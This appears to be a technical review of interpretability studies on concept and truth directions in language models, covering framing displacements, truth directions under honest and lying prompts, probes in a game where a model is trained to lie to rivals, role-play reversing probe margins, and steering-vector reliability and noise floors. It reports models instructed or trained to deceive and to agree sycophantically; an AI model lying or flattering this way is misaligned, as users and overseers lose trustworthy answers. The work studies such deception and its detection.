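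The remaining displacements still contained information about the concept. In Gemma-2-2B, averaging the remaining displacements from five lists, multiplying the result by 50 and adding it to the final residual stream made other members of the concept more likely as the next word and non-members less likely. Vectors from a different concept or in random directions had little effect.

The same subtraction would help Hu and colleagues compare words, but it would remove any framing effect that all words share along with the effects of position and the colon. To separate these effects, they would need several wordings of each framing and control templates with the same length and grammar but no particular framing.

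Testing several wordings of each framing would also show how reproducible the displacements are. When Lepori and colleagues shuffled the words in each list, which can also change the last word, the new displacements had an average cosine of at most about 0.6 (an angle of about 53°) with the original ones, even after the shared part was subtracted. With one wording per framing, we can't tell whether "sensory and perceptual properties" moves "violin" in a direction associated with perception in general or only with that phrase.

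### Predicting displacements in another model

The transport test of Hu and colleagues gives the best evidence that the differences between words are more than noise. It compares relations between words, because displacements in two models are not directly comparable. The models have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions.

They set aside a fifth of the words and predict the displacement of each in Llama 3.1 8B. For "violin", say, they compute the cosine between its displacement and that of each remaining word in Qwen2.5-7B. The prediction is the sum of the remaining words' displacements in Llama, weighted by these cosines and divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If the displacement of "violin" in Qwen is similar to that of "flute" and unlike that of "doubt", the prediction for Llama leans towards the displacement of "flute".

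They score the predictions by the rank correlation between predicted and actual lengths over the held-out words, and by the cosine between predicted and actual displacements after subtracting the average displacement of the remaining words. Without the subtraction, the shared shift alone would give almost any prediction a high cosine.

One baseline shuffles the weights, and the other replaces the prediction with random noise of the same length. With Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B as targets, the real weights gave clearly positive scores on both measures at all three depths, while both baselines stayed near zero. The targets come from different model families than Qwen, so a shared origin is unlikely to explain the scores.

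The test shows that the models share a pattern in how individual words move, but not that the pattern reflects meaning. All the models read the same words in the same phrases. If adjectives move differently from nouns after "evoked by", or rare words from common ones, that pattern would transfer too, and shuffling the weights would destroy it just as thoroughly. A harder baseline would take the weights from similarities between the neutral vectors, or between Word2Vec vectors. If those weights predicted the displacements equally well, the models' similar word representations would explain the transfer.

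Lepori and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility. They predicted the displacements in their lists from the average of the four words' input embeddings, using one linear map for all concepts. In most layers, the predictions for new lists reached more than 80 per cent of the upper limit set by the shuffled lists. They were also better than predictions from maps trained on mismatched pairs of lists and displacements. The lists differ from Hu and colleagues' templates, but the result shows that a word's embedding and those of its neighbours can largely determine the reproducible part of its displacement.

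Hu and colleagues also compared models on the full set of displacements. They used Qwen2.5-32B as the reference and measured how closely 16 other models matched it in the similarities between words' displacements. This agreement correlated at 0.78 with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but at only 0.31 with its size. Five of the 16 models belong to the same family as the reference, which could explain part of the correlation with MMLU.

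### What uneven geometry could change

Taking displacements cancels any mean that the vectors share under both templates, so the directional deviation needs no correction for it. But the shared mean remains in the denominator of the normalised magnitude. If unrelated vectors have a baseline cosine of B, a displacement as long as the word-specific part of the vector has a normalised magnitude of √(1 − B), which is 0.89 when B is 0.2 and 0.10 when B is 0.99. Normalised magnitudes from different models or layers are therefore not comparable. The rank correlations within one layer are safer, because a large shared mean makes the denominator nearly the same for every word.

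Rogue dimensions could affect both measures. Suppose a framing changes one large coordinate by 50 for every word, and the other coordinates change by a total length of 50 in unrelated directions. Every displacement is then 45° from the mean direction, and the spherical variance is 0.62 rad², well inside the reported range, even though a single coordinate produced the whole shared shift. This is a particular concern for Qwen2.5, because Li and Subramani found extreme values in the middle layers of a smaller version. It is less likely to explain the results for Llama, which has a spherical variance in the same range but much more even activations at ordinary words.

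Hu and colleagues compared their measures of agreement between models with the values from 200 random permutations. This corrects for chance agreement, but not for coordinates or directions that dominate the displacements in each model. Standardising the vectors over all words and templates before computing the displacements would show whether the shared shift and the correlations depend on a few coordinates.

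## Truth directions under honest and lying prompts

When Hu and colleagues compared states, about half of the movement they measured was a shift common to all words. Such a shift cancels out of the truth directions that Yang and colleagues compare under honest and lying prompts. The cosine between the honest and lying directions is near 1 in early layers and well below 0 in late layers. Yang and colleagues call this change rotation, but two components with fixed directions can produce the same cosines.

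### The experiment

The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with further tests on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The tests use simple factual statements and questions and answers from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. For example, the model might have to say whether "Antananarivo is a name of a country" is true, both after a fixed control prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and after each of 156 prompts that ask for false answers. Yang and colleagues drop trials where the model disobeys, then compute the true-minus-false direction for each prompt at every layer, using all activation dimensions.

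Two other tasks require the model to change its answer. For sycophancy, 100 system prompts tell the model to agree with the user, who then states a wrong opinion. In the spatial task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table, and the model says whether an object is on the left or right, from Alice's point of view in the control condition and from Bob's in the other. The hallucination task is a negative control, since the model is not told to change its answer. This task compares questions the model got right in at least 8 of 10 attempts with questions it got wrong in at least 8.

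A linear classifier on Llama's early and middle layers could separate true from false statements under both honest and lying prompts. The cosine between the truth directions for the two types of prompt began to fall at about layer 9. It also fell when the prompt gave the model a motive to lie without mentioning lying, for example by casting it as a car salesman. The pattern was noisier in Olmo, which followed the lying prompts less often.

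The shared mean does not affect these directions, but unequal variances still do. Suppose true and false statements differ by 10 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 50, and by 2 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1. If a lying prompt reverses only the smaller difference, the raw directions are (10, 2) and (10, −2), with a cosine of 0.92. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changes the cosine to −0.98. Yang and colleagues use raw activations, so high-variance coordinates could hide a reversal or produce a false one.

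### The rotation score needs a null value

Yang and colleagues give each prompt a score r, the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. A fall from 1 to −1 gives an r of 2. They test the score by shuffling the true and false labels 10,000 times and recomputing both directions and r each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an r at least as high as the real labels do.

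| Task | Prompts | Mean r | Lowest late cosine if the early one reaches 1 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | −0.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial reasoning | 20 | 1.402 | −0.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | −0.16 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |

These p-values don't match the paper's main text, which groups sycophancy with lying and treats hallucination as the exception. Sycophancy has the higher score, but about 63 per cent of shuffles scored at least as high, whereas the lower score for hallucination is significant.

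A score that picks the largest of many noisy differences tends to be above zero even if the true values are all the same. Llama has 32 layers, so r is the largest difference among 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of an early and a late layer. Suppose the true cosine is the same at every layer and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 16 early values then exceeds the lowest of the 16 late ones by about 0.35 on average. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a measured example of the same problem, using the AUC, the probability that a random true item scores above a random false one. Chance is 0.5, but with shuffled labels and a free choice of layer, the average AUC was 0.588.

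Shuffled labels often reached 1.16, which selection alone can hardly explain. A better explanation is that both conditions use the same statements. In the earliest layers, the honest and lying activations largely overlap, so if each statement keeps its shuffled label in both conditions, the two directions are differences between nearly the same averages. Their cosine is then close to 1 even if the layer contains no information about truth. Early layers may in fact lack this information. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), truth probes in the first ten layers of Gemma-2-9B were only 48 to 53 per cent accurate under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts.

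In late layers, even shuffled directions can reverse. Suppose the model is about to answer "True" to 54 of the 100 statements in one shuffled group and 46 of the 100 in the other. If a prompt then makes it reverse every answer, the counts become 46 and 54. The difference between the groups changes sign along whatever direction represents the answer, although the labels are random. The high p-value for sycophancy therefore means that r can't be used to attribute the drop to the truth labels, but it doesn't rule out a reversal. Known and hallucinated answers come from different questions, so their shuffled directions have much less in common, which may be why a score of 0.881 was significant. Comparing scores across tasks requires knowing the typical shuffled score for each task.

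### Two components that never turn

Under an honest prompt, the model answers "True" to true statements and "False" to false ones, so the true-minus-false direction combines two differences in activation. Let t be the difference due to the truth of the statement, and a the difference due to the upcoming answer, "True" minus "False". The direction under the honest prompt is t + a. If the model always gives the opposite answer under a lying prompt, the direction becomes t − a.

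If t and a are perpendicular, both directions have the length √(‖t‖² + ‖a‖²), and their dot product is ‖t‖² − ‖a‖². Hence

cos θ = (‖t‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖a‖²).

| ‖a‖ / ‖t‖ | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 53° |
| 1 | 0.00 | 90° |
| 1.6 | −0.44 | 116° |
| 3 | −0.80 | 143° |

The cosine falls from 1 towards −1 as the planned answer forms across the layers, while the truth component t and the planned-answer component a keep their directions. If a were about 1.6 times as long as t, that would be enough to produce the average lying score of 1.447.

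The cosine at one layer cannot decide between this account and a rotation, because any two vectors u and v of equal length fit both. Setting t = (u + v)/2 and a = (u − v)/2 gives t + a = u and t − a = v, and t·a = (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)/4 = 0. The accounts differ only in how the directions at a late layer relate to the direction that both prompts shared earlier. At a cosine of −0.5, for example, they predict these angles to the shared early direction:

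| Late-layer vector | If the lying direction turns | If t and a are fixed and a grows |
|---|---|---|
| Honest direction | 0° | 60° |
| Lying direction | 120° | 60° |
| Half the sum of the two | 60° | 0° |

Yang and colleagues report cosines within each layer but not these comparisons between layers, so their results fit either column. Such a comparison would have to account for other changes with depth. Their class-separation test doesn't distinguish the columns either, because they train a separate classifier for each condition.

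The lengths of the directions would provide another check, because the squared lengths of the honest and lying directions differ by 4t·a if t and a are not perpendicular. Yang and colleagues don't give lengths. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) do so for a related comparison. For each statement, they subtract the activation before a false completion from the activation before a true one, both with and without a passage of context. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, context multiplied the squared length by between 1.01 and 1.34 on average, depending on the dataset. But swapping a statement's true and false labels would reverse both of its vectors and leave the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths unchanged. The measurements would be the same if every truth label were wrong, so they describe the contrast between supporting and rejecting a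 statement, which need not involve truth.

### Trials that separate truth from the planned answer

Yang and colleagues drop trials in which the model didn't follow the instruction, so the planned answer matches the truth in every honest trial and contradicts it in every lying one. This ensures that they study actual lies, but it also makes it impossible to estimate t and a separately within either condition.

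In the discarded trials, the model tells the truth despite a lying prompt. Truth and answer agree again, so under the two-component account both directions should be t + a and r should be near zero apart from noise. For these failed lies, Yang and colleagues report an average r of 1.030 over six prompts, compared with 1.448 over 150 prompts for successful lies. The reduction fits the account, but the remaining 1.030 fits only if it is mostly noise, which is plausible with six prompts and a score that selects extremes. Two components may also be too few. When Yang and colleagues followed single trials through the layers, failed lies matched neither honest answers nor successful lies along the true-false direction.

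*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates truth from the answer more cleanly. In its game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Two letters, redrawn on every trial, stand for the answers. On ally trials, the true bit always equals the required answer, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

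A version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward to play the game lied on every rival trial. In its final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, so they ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The algebra predicts this contrast. A probe along t + a separates rival trials by (t + a)·(t − a) = ‖t‖² − ‖a‖², which is negative when a is longer than t. A probe along t separates both rival and ally trials by ‖t‖².

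Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. The planned answer then adds nothing to the difference between the bits, so only t remains, and a probe along t + a should still work. The ally-trained probes had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Yang and colleagues could run the same check by adding a prompt such as "Always answer True". If the components are fixed, the truth direction under that prompt should lie midway between the honest and lying ones.

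Jayabahu also added the probe directions to the activations of a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals. On rival trials with a bit of 1, adding different amounts of the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers between 0.16 and 0.93. The direction trained on both kinds of trial moved it only between 0.37 and 0.52. One would expect this if the ally-trained direction contains much of a and the other direction is mainly t.

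A perfect AUC for one fixed direction rules out a complete reversal of the truth direction, because no fixed direction could then rank true above false in both conditions, but it doesn't rule out a partial turn. The probes trained on both honest and lying trials also had about twice as many examples, and they may be detecting a copy of the bit that the model retained from the prompt. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, probes trained on both kinds of trial still reached an AUC of 1.000 in later layers, but no model lied reliably in that version.

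Earlier work on negation found a similar pair of components. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes truth in affirmative and negated sentences with a general direction and a second direction whose sign flips when the sentence contains "not". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* computes them as the sum and difference of the affirmative and negated truth directions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the sign-flipping direction explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10 per cent. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and the general direction dominated from the middle layers on. As a result, probes trained on affirmative sentences ranked false negated sentences above true ones almost perfectly in layers 4 to 10, but ranked them correctly in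 later layers.

The affirmative and negated directions should therefore move closer together at depths where the honest and lying directions move apart, in the same model. Both changes are simple to describe with components, if the one tied to "not" shrinks while the one tied to the planned answer grows, but they are hard to describe as a single rotation.

### Attention heads that affect both the answer and the cosine

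To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues ran the model on honest prompts but replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with their average outputs under lying prompts. They used 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each. Most heads had little or no effect when replaced alone, and the influential ones were concentrated in layers 13 to 15. Replacing a handful of the top heads together produced most of the change in the model's answers, and r between the original and altered honest runs rose with that change. Replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect on the answers or on r.

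Yang and colleagues say this doesn't directly establish that rotation affects behavior, and conclude only that the two have some common cause. Under the two-component account, that cause might be heads that lead the model to plan the opposite answer, since these would change both its output and the sign of a. If the averages cover both true and false statements, the replaced outputs are the same for every statement, so they can convey that the prompt calls for lies but not which statements are true. Later parts of the model would then have to combine that information with the truth of each statement.

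*Localizing Lying in Llama* had made the opposite replacement in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, copying the outputs of heads from honest runs into lying ones. Doing this for all heads in layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2 to 63 per cent. Doing it for 46 of those heads raised the share to 83 per cent on one set of scientific facts. Before about layer 23, many probes trained on the heads' outputs under the honest prompt transferred well to the lying prompt. After that, transfer accuracy fell as low as 10 per cent, and the weights of probes trained under the two prompts became anti-parallel. The paper suggests looking for a context-independent representation of truth in earlier layers, but Jayabahu's results show that one direction can work for both conditions even in the last layer.

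### Re-estimated directions and fixed probes

A researcher can compare conditions by estimating a new direction in each, as Yang and colleagues do, or by applying one fixed probe to all. Jayabahu did both with 14 variants of a system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, the same model family and size as in the main rotation experiment. Probes retrained on each variant's ally trials had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe trained under a reference prompt had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one variant, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both classified the ally trials perfectly.

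When truth and answer coincide, many mixtures of t and a separate the examples, and small differences in the data can determine which one a probe learns. A low cosine between retrained probes may therefore reflect a change in the probe more than a change in the model. This affects the comparison in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. It is less of a problem for Yang and colleagues, who use a difference of means, which the data fully determine.

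Ordinary instructions can also lower the cosine between probes. Poulis and colleagues compared probes for bare statements with probes for the same statements after "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two probes' weights were almost orthogonal, even though neither prompt included an instruction to lie. Probes for differently worded questions aligned closely with each other. The choice of control prompt can matter as much as the lying prompt, and Yang and colleagues kept their control prompt fixed.

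Probes can also fail when reused without retraining. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on the game with a stated bit to the version with an inferred bit, the AUC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

### A fixed probe along a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, apply a fixed probe at successive points in a conversation. Their main model is Gemma 3 27B. They append a yes-or-no question and one of its two possible answers, then read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". The probe, a logistic regression trained on general questions such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, gives each answer a score φ. They sum the score differences over all questions in a set:

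margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)].

A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one that they score lower.

They first trained a probe with no preceding conversation and tested it after telling the model that it was opposite day. When they added two examples of reversed answers, the margin became negative, so the probe might have been tracking the answer expected of the model rather than the truth. To prevent this, they added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data. As with Jayabahu's remedy, truth and the expected answer then no longer always agree in the training data.

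Even the improved probe reversed for some questions. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a published conversation about whether the model is conscious, and another in which the model talks about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin became negative for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed positive for general ones. The model's accuracy also fell from 78 per cent to zero on chakra questions and from 86 to 36 per cent on consciousness questions, but was still 95 per cent on general factual questions.

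The reversals depended on the role the model played. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A conversation the model had taken part in gave results similar to a replayed script. Stories changed the margin much less. One about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and one about a language model becoming conscious had somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to role-play rather than a deeper change in what the model knows or believes.

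The opposite-day training only partly rules out the possibility that the probe is tracking the planned answer, meaning what the current character would say. It trains the probe to ignore a rule that reverses every answer, but a role reverses answers on only some topics. In the conversations, the margins and the answers changed together, as they would if the probe were tracking the planned answer.

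### What a margin can and cannot show

A fixed probe has the form φ(h) = w·h + b, so b cancels from the margin. If Δ is the activation for the factual answer minus that for the non-factual one, each question contributes

w·Δ = ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Δ. The product mixes length and angle. If w has length 1, a drop in the margin from 10 to 5 could mean that Δ shrank from 10 to 5 without turning, or that it kept its length and turned by 60°. It could also have doubled in length and turned by 75.5°.

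A negative sign shows that Δ is more than 90° from w, but Δ may have turned by much less than 90°. For example, if w = (1, 0) and Δ changes from (3, 10) to (−3, 10), the contribution reverses from 3 to −3, but Δ turns by only 33° and keeps the same length. A researcher using the fixed probe would see a complete reversal, while one who re-estimated the direction would report a cosine of 0.83 between the old and new Δ.

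The margin alone also cannot show whether the concept direction or the statements moved. The model might now represent factual answers along another direction, or the answers on the conversation's topic might have changed sides along the old one. The margin for general questions remained positive in the same conversations, so the probe's direction still distinguished factual answers to those questions. This favors the second explanation. Re-estimating a direction from the topic questions before and after the conversation would show how far their answers moved in the dimensions that the probe ignores.

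Directions used to change the model's behavior can fail in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues estimated one such direction at the token before the answer. Adding it pushed the model towards "Yes" in an empty context but towards "No" after the chakra conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it worked roughly as it had in the empty context. This direction comes from a different position than the representations behind the margins, so the experiment doesn't show that those representations cause the answers.

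The token position may also explain an apparently conflicting result. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, then applied a fixed truth probe to statements that are false today but that the figure would have believed. The model adopted the identity in every test, but they found little change in its representation of truth. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of a statement in the user's turn, before the model begins to answer. Lampinen and colleagues read it at the answer itself, where a component for the expected answer should be much larger.

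The framing also differs, because a prompt to play Darwin makes the pretence explicit, as a story does. Measuring the margin at both the end of the statement and the answer in the same conversation would distinguish the two explanations. If the margin reversed only at the answer, the planned answer would be the more likely cause. If it also reversed at the end of the statement, the conversation must have changed how the model represents the statement before it starts to answer.

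## Steering vectors from different prompt formats, and sampling noise

A concept direction can change with the prompt format, even when the prompts ask for the same behavior. Steering vectors are concept directions that researchers add to the residual stream to make a behavior more likely. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using seven prompt formats. The cosines between formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling error could account for some of the difference between formats, so interpreting these cosines requires knowing how well two estimates agree when the format stays the same.

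### Seven formats for one behavior

Each behavior has a dataset of questions with two possible answers. For example, one question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and taking the 10 dollars is the myopic answer. The positive and negative prompts can differ in three ways. Prefilling adds the letter of the myopic answer to the positive prompt and the other letter to the negative one. An instruction before the question can encourage the behavior in the positive prompt and discourage it in the negative one, and five worked examples can do the same. Each format uses at least one of these differences, because the two prompts would otherwise be identical, so there are seven formats.

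For each format, Braun and colleagues averaged the differences between positive and negative activations at layer 13 over 250 questions:

| Formats compared | Cosines |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| The four with a prefilled answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Prefilled with an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| The three without a prefilled answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |

The lowest cosines must therefore be between a format with a prefilled answer and one without. Without prefilling, the researchers read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses between A and B. With prefilling, they read it at the answer letter, where the choice is already in the text and the next token is probably a closing bracket. Braun and colleagues suggest that the two positions require different computations. Position can't explain all of the difference, though, because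 the three formats without a prefilled answer share a position and their vectors are still 64° to 71° apart.

Agreement between formats can also depend on the model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors from prompts with four kinds of cue. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of the cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, while smaller models showed no consistent alignment. Each vector came from its own layer, between 12 and 41 for these three, so the cosines reflect differences in depth as well as in cue.

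### Different directions with correlated effects

Braun and colleagues added each vector to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured how much the score of the matching answer rose relative to the other answer. All seven formats had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. In a master's thesis that extends the paper, Braun correlated the effects of different formats across the 36 datasets and found many correlations above 0.8.

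Nearly perpendicular steering vectors can have the same effect because the model's answer depends on only some directions. Suppose the answer's score rises by 1 for each unit along the first coordinate and does not depend on the others. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1, but both raise the score by 1.

The correlation across datasets shows that behaviors that are easy to steer with one format tend to be easy to steer with another, but not that the vectors affect individual questions in the same way. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and the vectors from the five-example format had negative rank correlations with those from many other formats. Depending on the format, steering moved 29 to 43 per cent of the answers in the wrong direction, so the dataset averages obscure large differences between questions.

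*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a related result for vectors trained to imitate the effect of a prompt. Methods that add a vector at every layer could closely reproduce the prompted activations even though their vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. Many different sets of vectors can lead to the same activation because the activation at each layer also contains the effects of all earlier additions.

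### Function vectors and concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked whether a model represents a relation, such as "antonym", the same way in every prompt format. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models on seven relations in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French) and multiple-choice questions in English. Each prompt contained three or five examples of the relation, followed by a new word. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

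The researchers built two kinds of vector, each a sum of the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token. For function vectors, they chose the heads with the most effect on the answer. To measure this effect, they first corrupted the prompts by replacing the input words in the examples, as in "house → cold", to remove the relation. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

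Heads for concept vectors were chosen by similarity. The cosine between a head's outputs was computed for every pair of prompts, and these cosines were rank-correlated with a table that has a 1 for pairs with the same relation and a 0 for all others. A head scores well if, for example, its outputs for "antonym" are similar in every format and differ from its outputs for other relations. In all four models, the five best heads for concept vectors did not overlap with the five best of the other kind.

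In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, but function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors clustered by relation, and those from the same type of question had an average cosine of only 0.55. Part of this contrast results from the method, because Opiełka and colleagues selected the concept-vector heads for their consistency across formats.

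The function vectors could be nearly orthogonal even if the relation itself had the same direction in every format. A function vector includes whatever the format contributes because, unlike a steering vector, it is not a difference between classes. Suppose the function vector for "antonym" is (3, 0, 1) in open-ended questions and (0, 3, 1) in multiple-choice questions, while "synonym" is (3, 0, −1) and (0, 3, −1). The two "antonym" vectors have a cosine of 0.1, and the open-ended vectors for the two relations have a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting each format's average leaves (0, 0, 1) for "antonym" in both formats.

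The format's contribution does matter for steering. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of antonyms followed by two of translation into French, then added the "antonym" vectors. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B originally gave a 49 per cent probability to the first piece of the French translation and 2 per cent to "sweet". These are the largest increases after steering, in percentage points:

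| Source of the "antonym" vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the function vectors carried both the relation and the format over to the new prompt. In the multiple-choice case, the bracket that precedes an answer letter displaced the answer. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the models towards French almost as much as those from French prompts, so the language component seems to be a general signal for translation or a foreign language.

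This test used different prompts from those that produced the vectors, so the selection of heads alone can't explain the concept vectors' consistency. But concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format, and almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The raw cosine between function vectors helps predict what they will do when added to a prompt.

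### The noise floor

All these vectors are averages over a limited number of examples. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) calculates how much two estimates of the same concept direction should differ because of sampling error alone.

Suppose the means of two classes are a distance δ apart, and each activation varies around its class mean with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. A researcher splits the n examples of each class in half and computes a direction from each half. The average of n/2 examples has an error variance of 2σ²/n per coordinate. The direction is the difference between two such averages, so its error variance is 4σ²/n per coordinate, or 4dσ²/n in total.

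The errors in the two halves are independent, so they add nothing to the average dot product, which is δ². They do add to the squared length of each estimate, which averages δ² + 4dσ²/n. Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives

cos ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ),  with κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ.

This value is the noise floor. Varshney checked the formula in simulations with 11 combinations of n, d and ρ, and the largest error was 0.0015.

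With 4,096 dimensions, 128 examples per class and ρ = 8, κ is 2 and the noise floor is 0.33. Two estimates of the same direction are then about 70° apart, although the classes hardly overlap, with means eight standard deviations apart along the true direction. Vectors that each use all n examples have half the error variance, so two independent ones agree at 1/(1 + 2/κ):

| ρ | κ | Cosine of two halves | Angle | Cosine of two full-size estimates |
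|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.33 | 71° | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.67 | 48° | 0.80 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.89 | 27° | 0.94 |
| 64 | 128 | 0.97 | 14° | 0.98 |

Real activations vary more in some coordinates than in others. If their within-class covariance matrix is Σ, the variance summed over all coordinates, tr Σ, replaces dσ². The average cosine depends only on this total, not on how the variance is distributed. But if a few directions contain most of the variance, the errors of the two halves can point in similar or opposite directions by chance, so the cosine varies much more from one split to the next.

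### Measured floors

Varshney estimated ρ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 dimensions, from 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. ρ was between 33 and 61 at the six layers he tested. The measured floors were between 0.979 and 0.994, so sampling error alone produces angles of 6° to 12° between halves. These two classes are unusually easy to separate, and a subtler concept could have a much lower floor.

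Varshney mainly studies quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, but a quantised model can be treated like any other condition. With 89 prompts per class, the original model's direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the 8-bit copy's direction and 0.9647 with the 4-bit copy's. Within the 4-bit copy, directions computed from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052 across splits. Varshney counts a change as detected only if the cosine between conditions is more than two standard deviations below this within-condition value, which here means below 0.9699. Only the 4-bit copy meets this criterion.

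The floor is the cosine between vectors computed from two halves of the examples. It has to come from the quantised model because quantisation may only make the activations noisier. If the floor came from the original model, we would then mistake the extra noise for a rotation. Even the quantised model's floor is too low for this comparison, because each half has fewer examples than the full set and because the two models read the same prompts, so most of their sampling error is identical and cancels. If quantisation had changed nothing, the cosine between the two models' vectors would lie between the floor and 1. A false positive is therefore unlikely, but the test can miss a small change.

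This also complicates Varshney's criticism of an earlier study, which reported a cosine of 0.996 for Llama-2-7B without stating the number of examples. By his estimates, the floor with 512 examples per class would be 0.992 or 0.997, depending on how one extrapolates ρ to a wider model. He concludes that the 0.996 can't show that the direction was preserved. But if the study used the same prompts for both models, the expected cosine with no change would be closer to 1, so 0.996 could even reflect a small real rotation.

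### Reused examples

Shared errors can also make unrelated directions look similar. Suppose again that there are 4,096 dimensions, 128 examples per class and ρ = 8, but the true directions in two conditions are perpendicular. In units of σ², each true direction has a squared length of 64, and so does each error. If the conditions use separate examples, the expected cosine is 0. If they use the same examples and have identical errors, the expected cosine is 64/128, or 0.5. If they share only the negative class, such as a set of neutral texts subtracted from both, half of each error's squared length comes from the shared examples and the expected cosine is 0.25.

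Comparing a sample with a larger set that contains it has a similar effect. For Gemma-3 12B, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* also compares vectors from three question collections (GPQA, MMLU and BBH) and from a pool. The GPQA, MMLU and pooled vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.91, while the BBH vector, which came from a very early layer, aligned with none of them. If the pool includes all three collections, its vector should partly resemble the GPQA and MMLU vectors even if the collections' vectors are unrelated, because the average of three perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.58 with each. Of these three cosines, only the one between the GPQA and MMLU vectors is unaffected by this overlap.

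Braun's thesis used such a comparison to decide how many questions a steering vector needs. For the plain prefilled format, it compared vectors from up to 150 questions with a reference vector from 500 that included them. With 150 questions, most datasets had cosines above 0.95. To find out what this implies for separate samples, let S be the squared length of the true direction and V the error variance from one question. A vector from m of the N reference questions then has an expected cosine with the reference vector of about

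√[(S + V/N) / (S + V/m)].

A cosine of 0.95 with m = 150 and N = 500 implies that V is about 24 times S. The cosine between two vectors computed from separate sets of questions would then be only 0.86 with 150 questions per set, and 0.91 with 250.

Braun and colleagues report that resampled vectors have cosines above 0.99 once each uses 200 to 500 examples. Each dataset has only 1,000 questions, so large random samples overlap, and this figure may also be too high. Still, the resampling floor of 0.91 is far above the lowest cosines between formats, which reach 0.07, so sampling noise cannot explain them.

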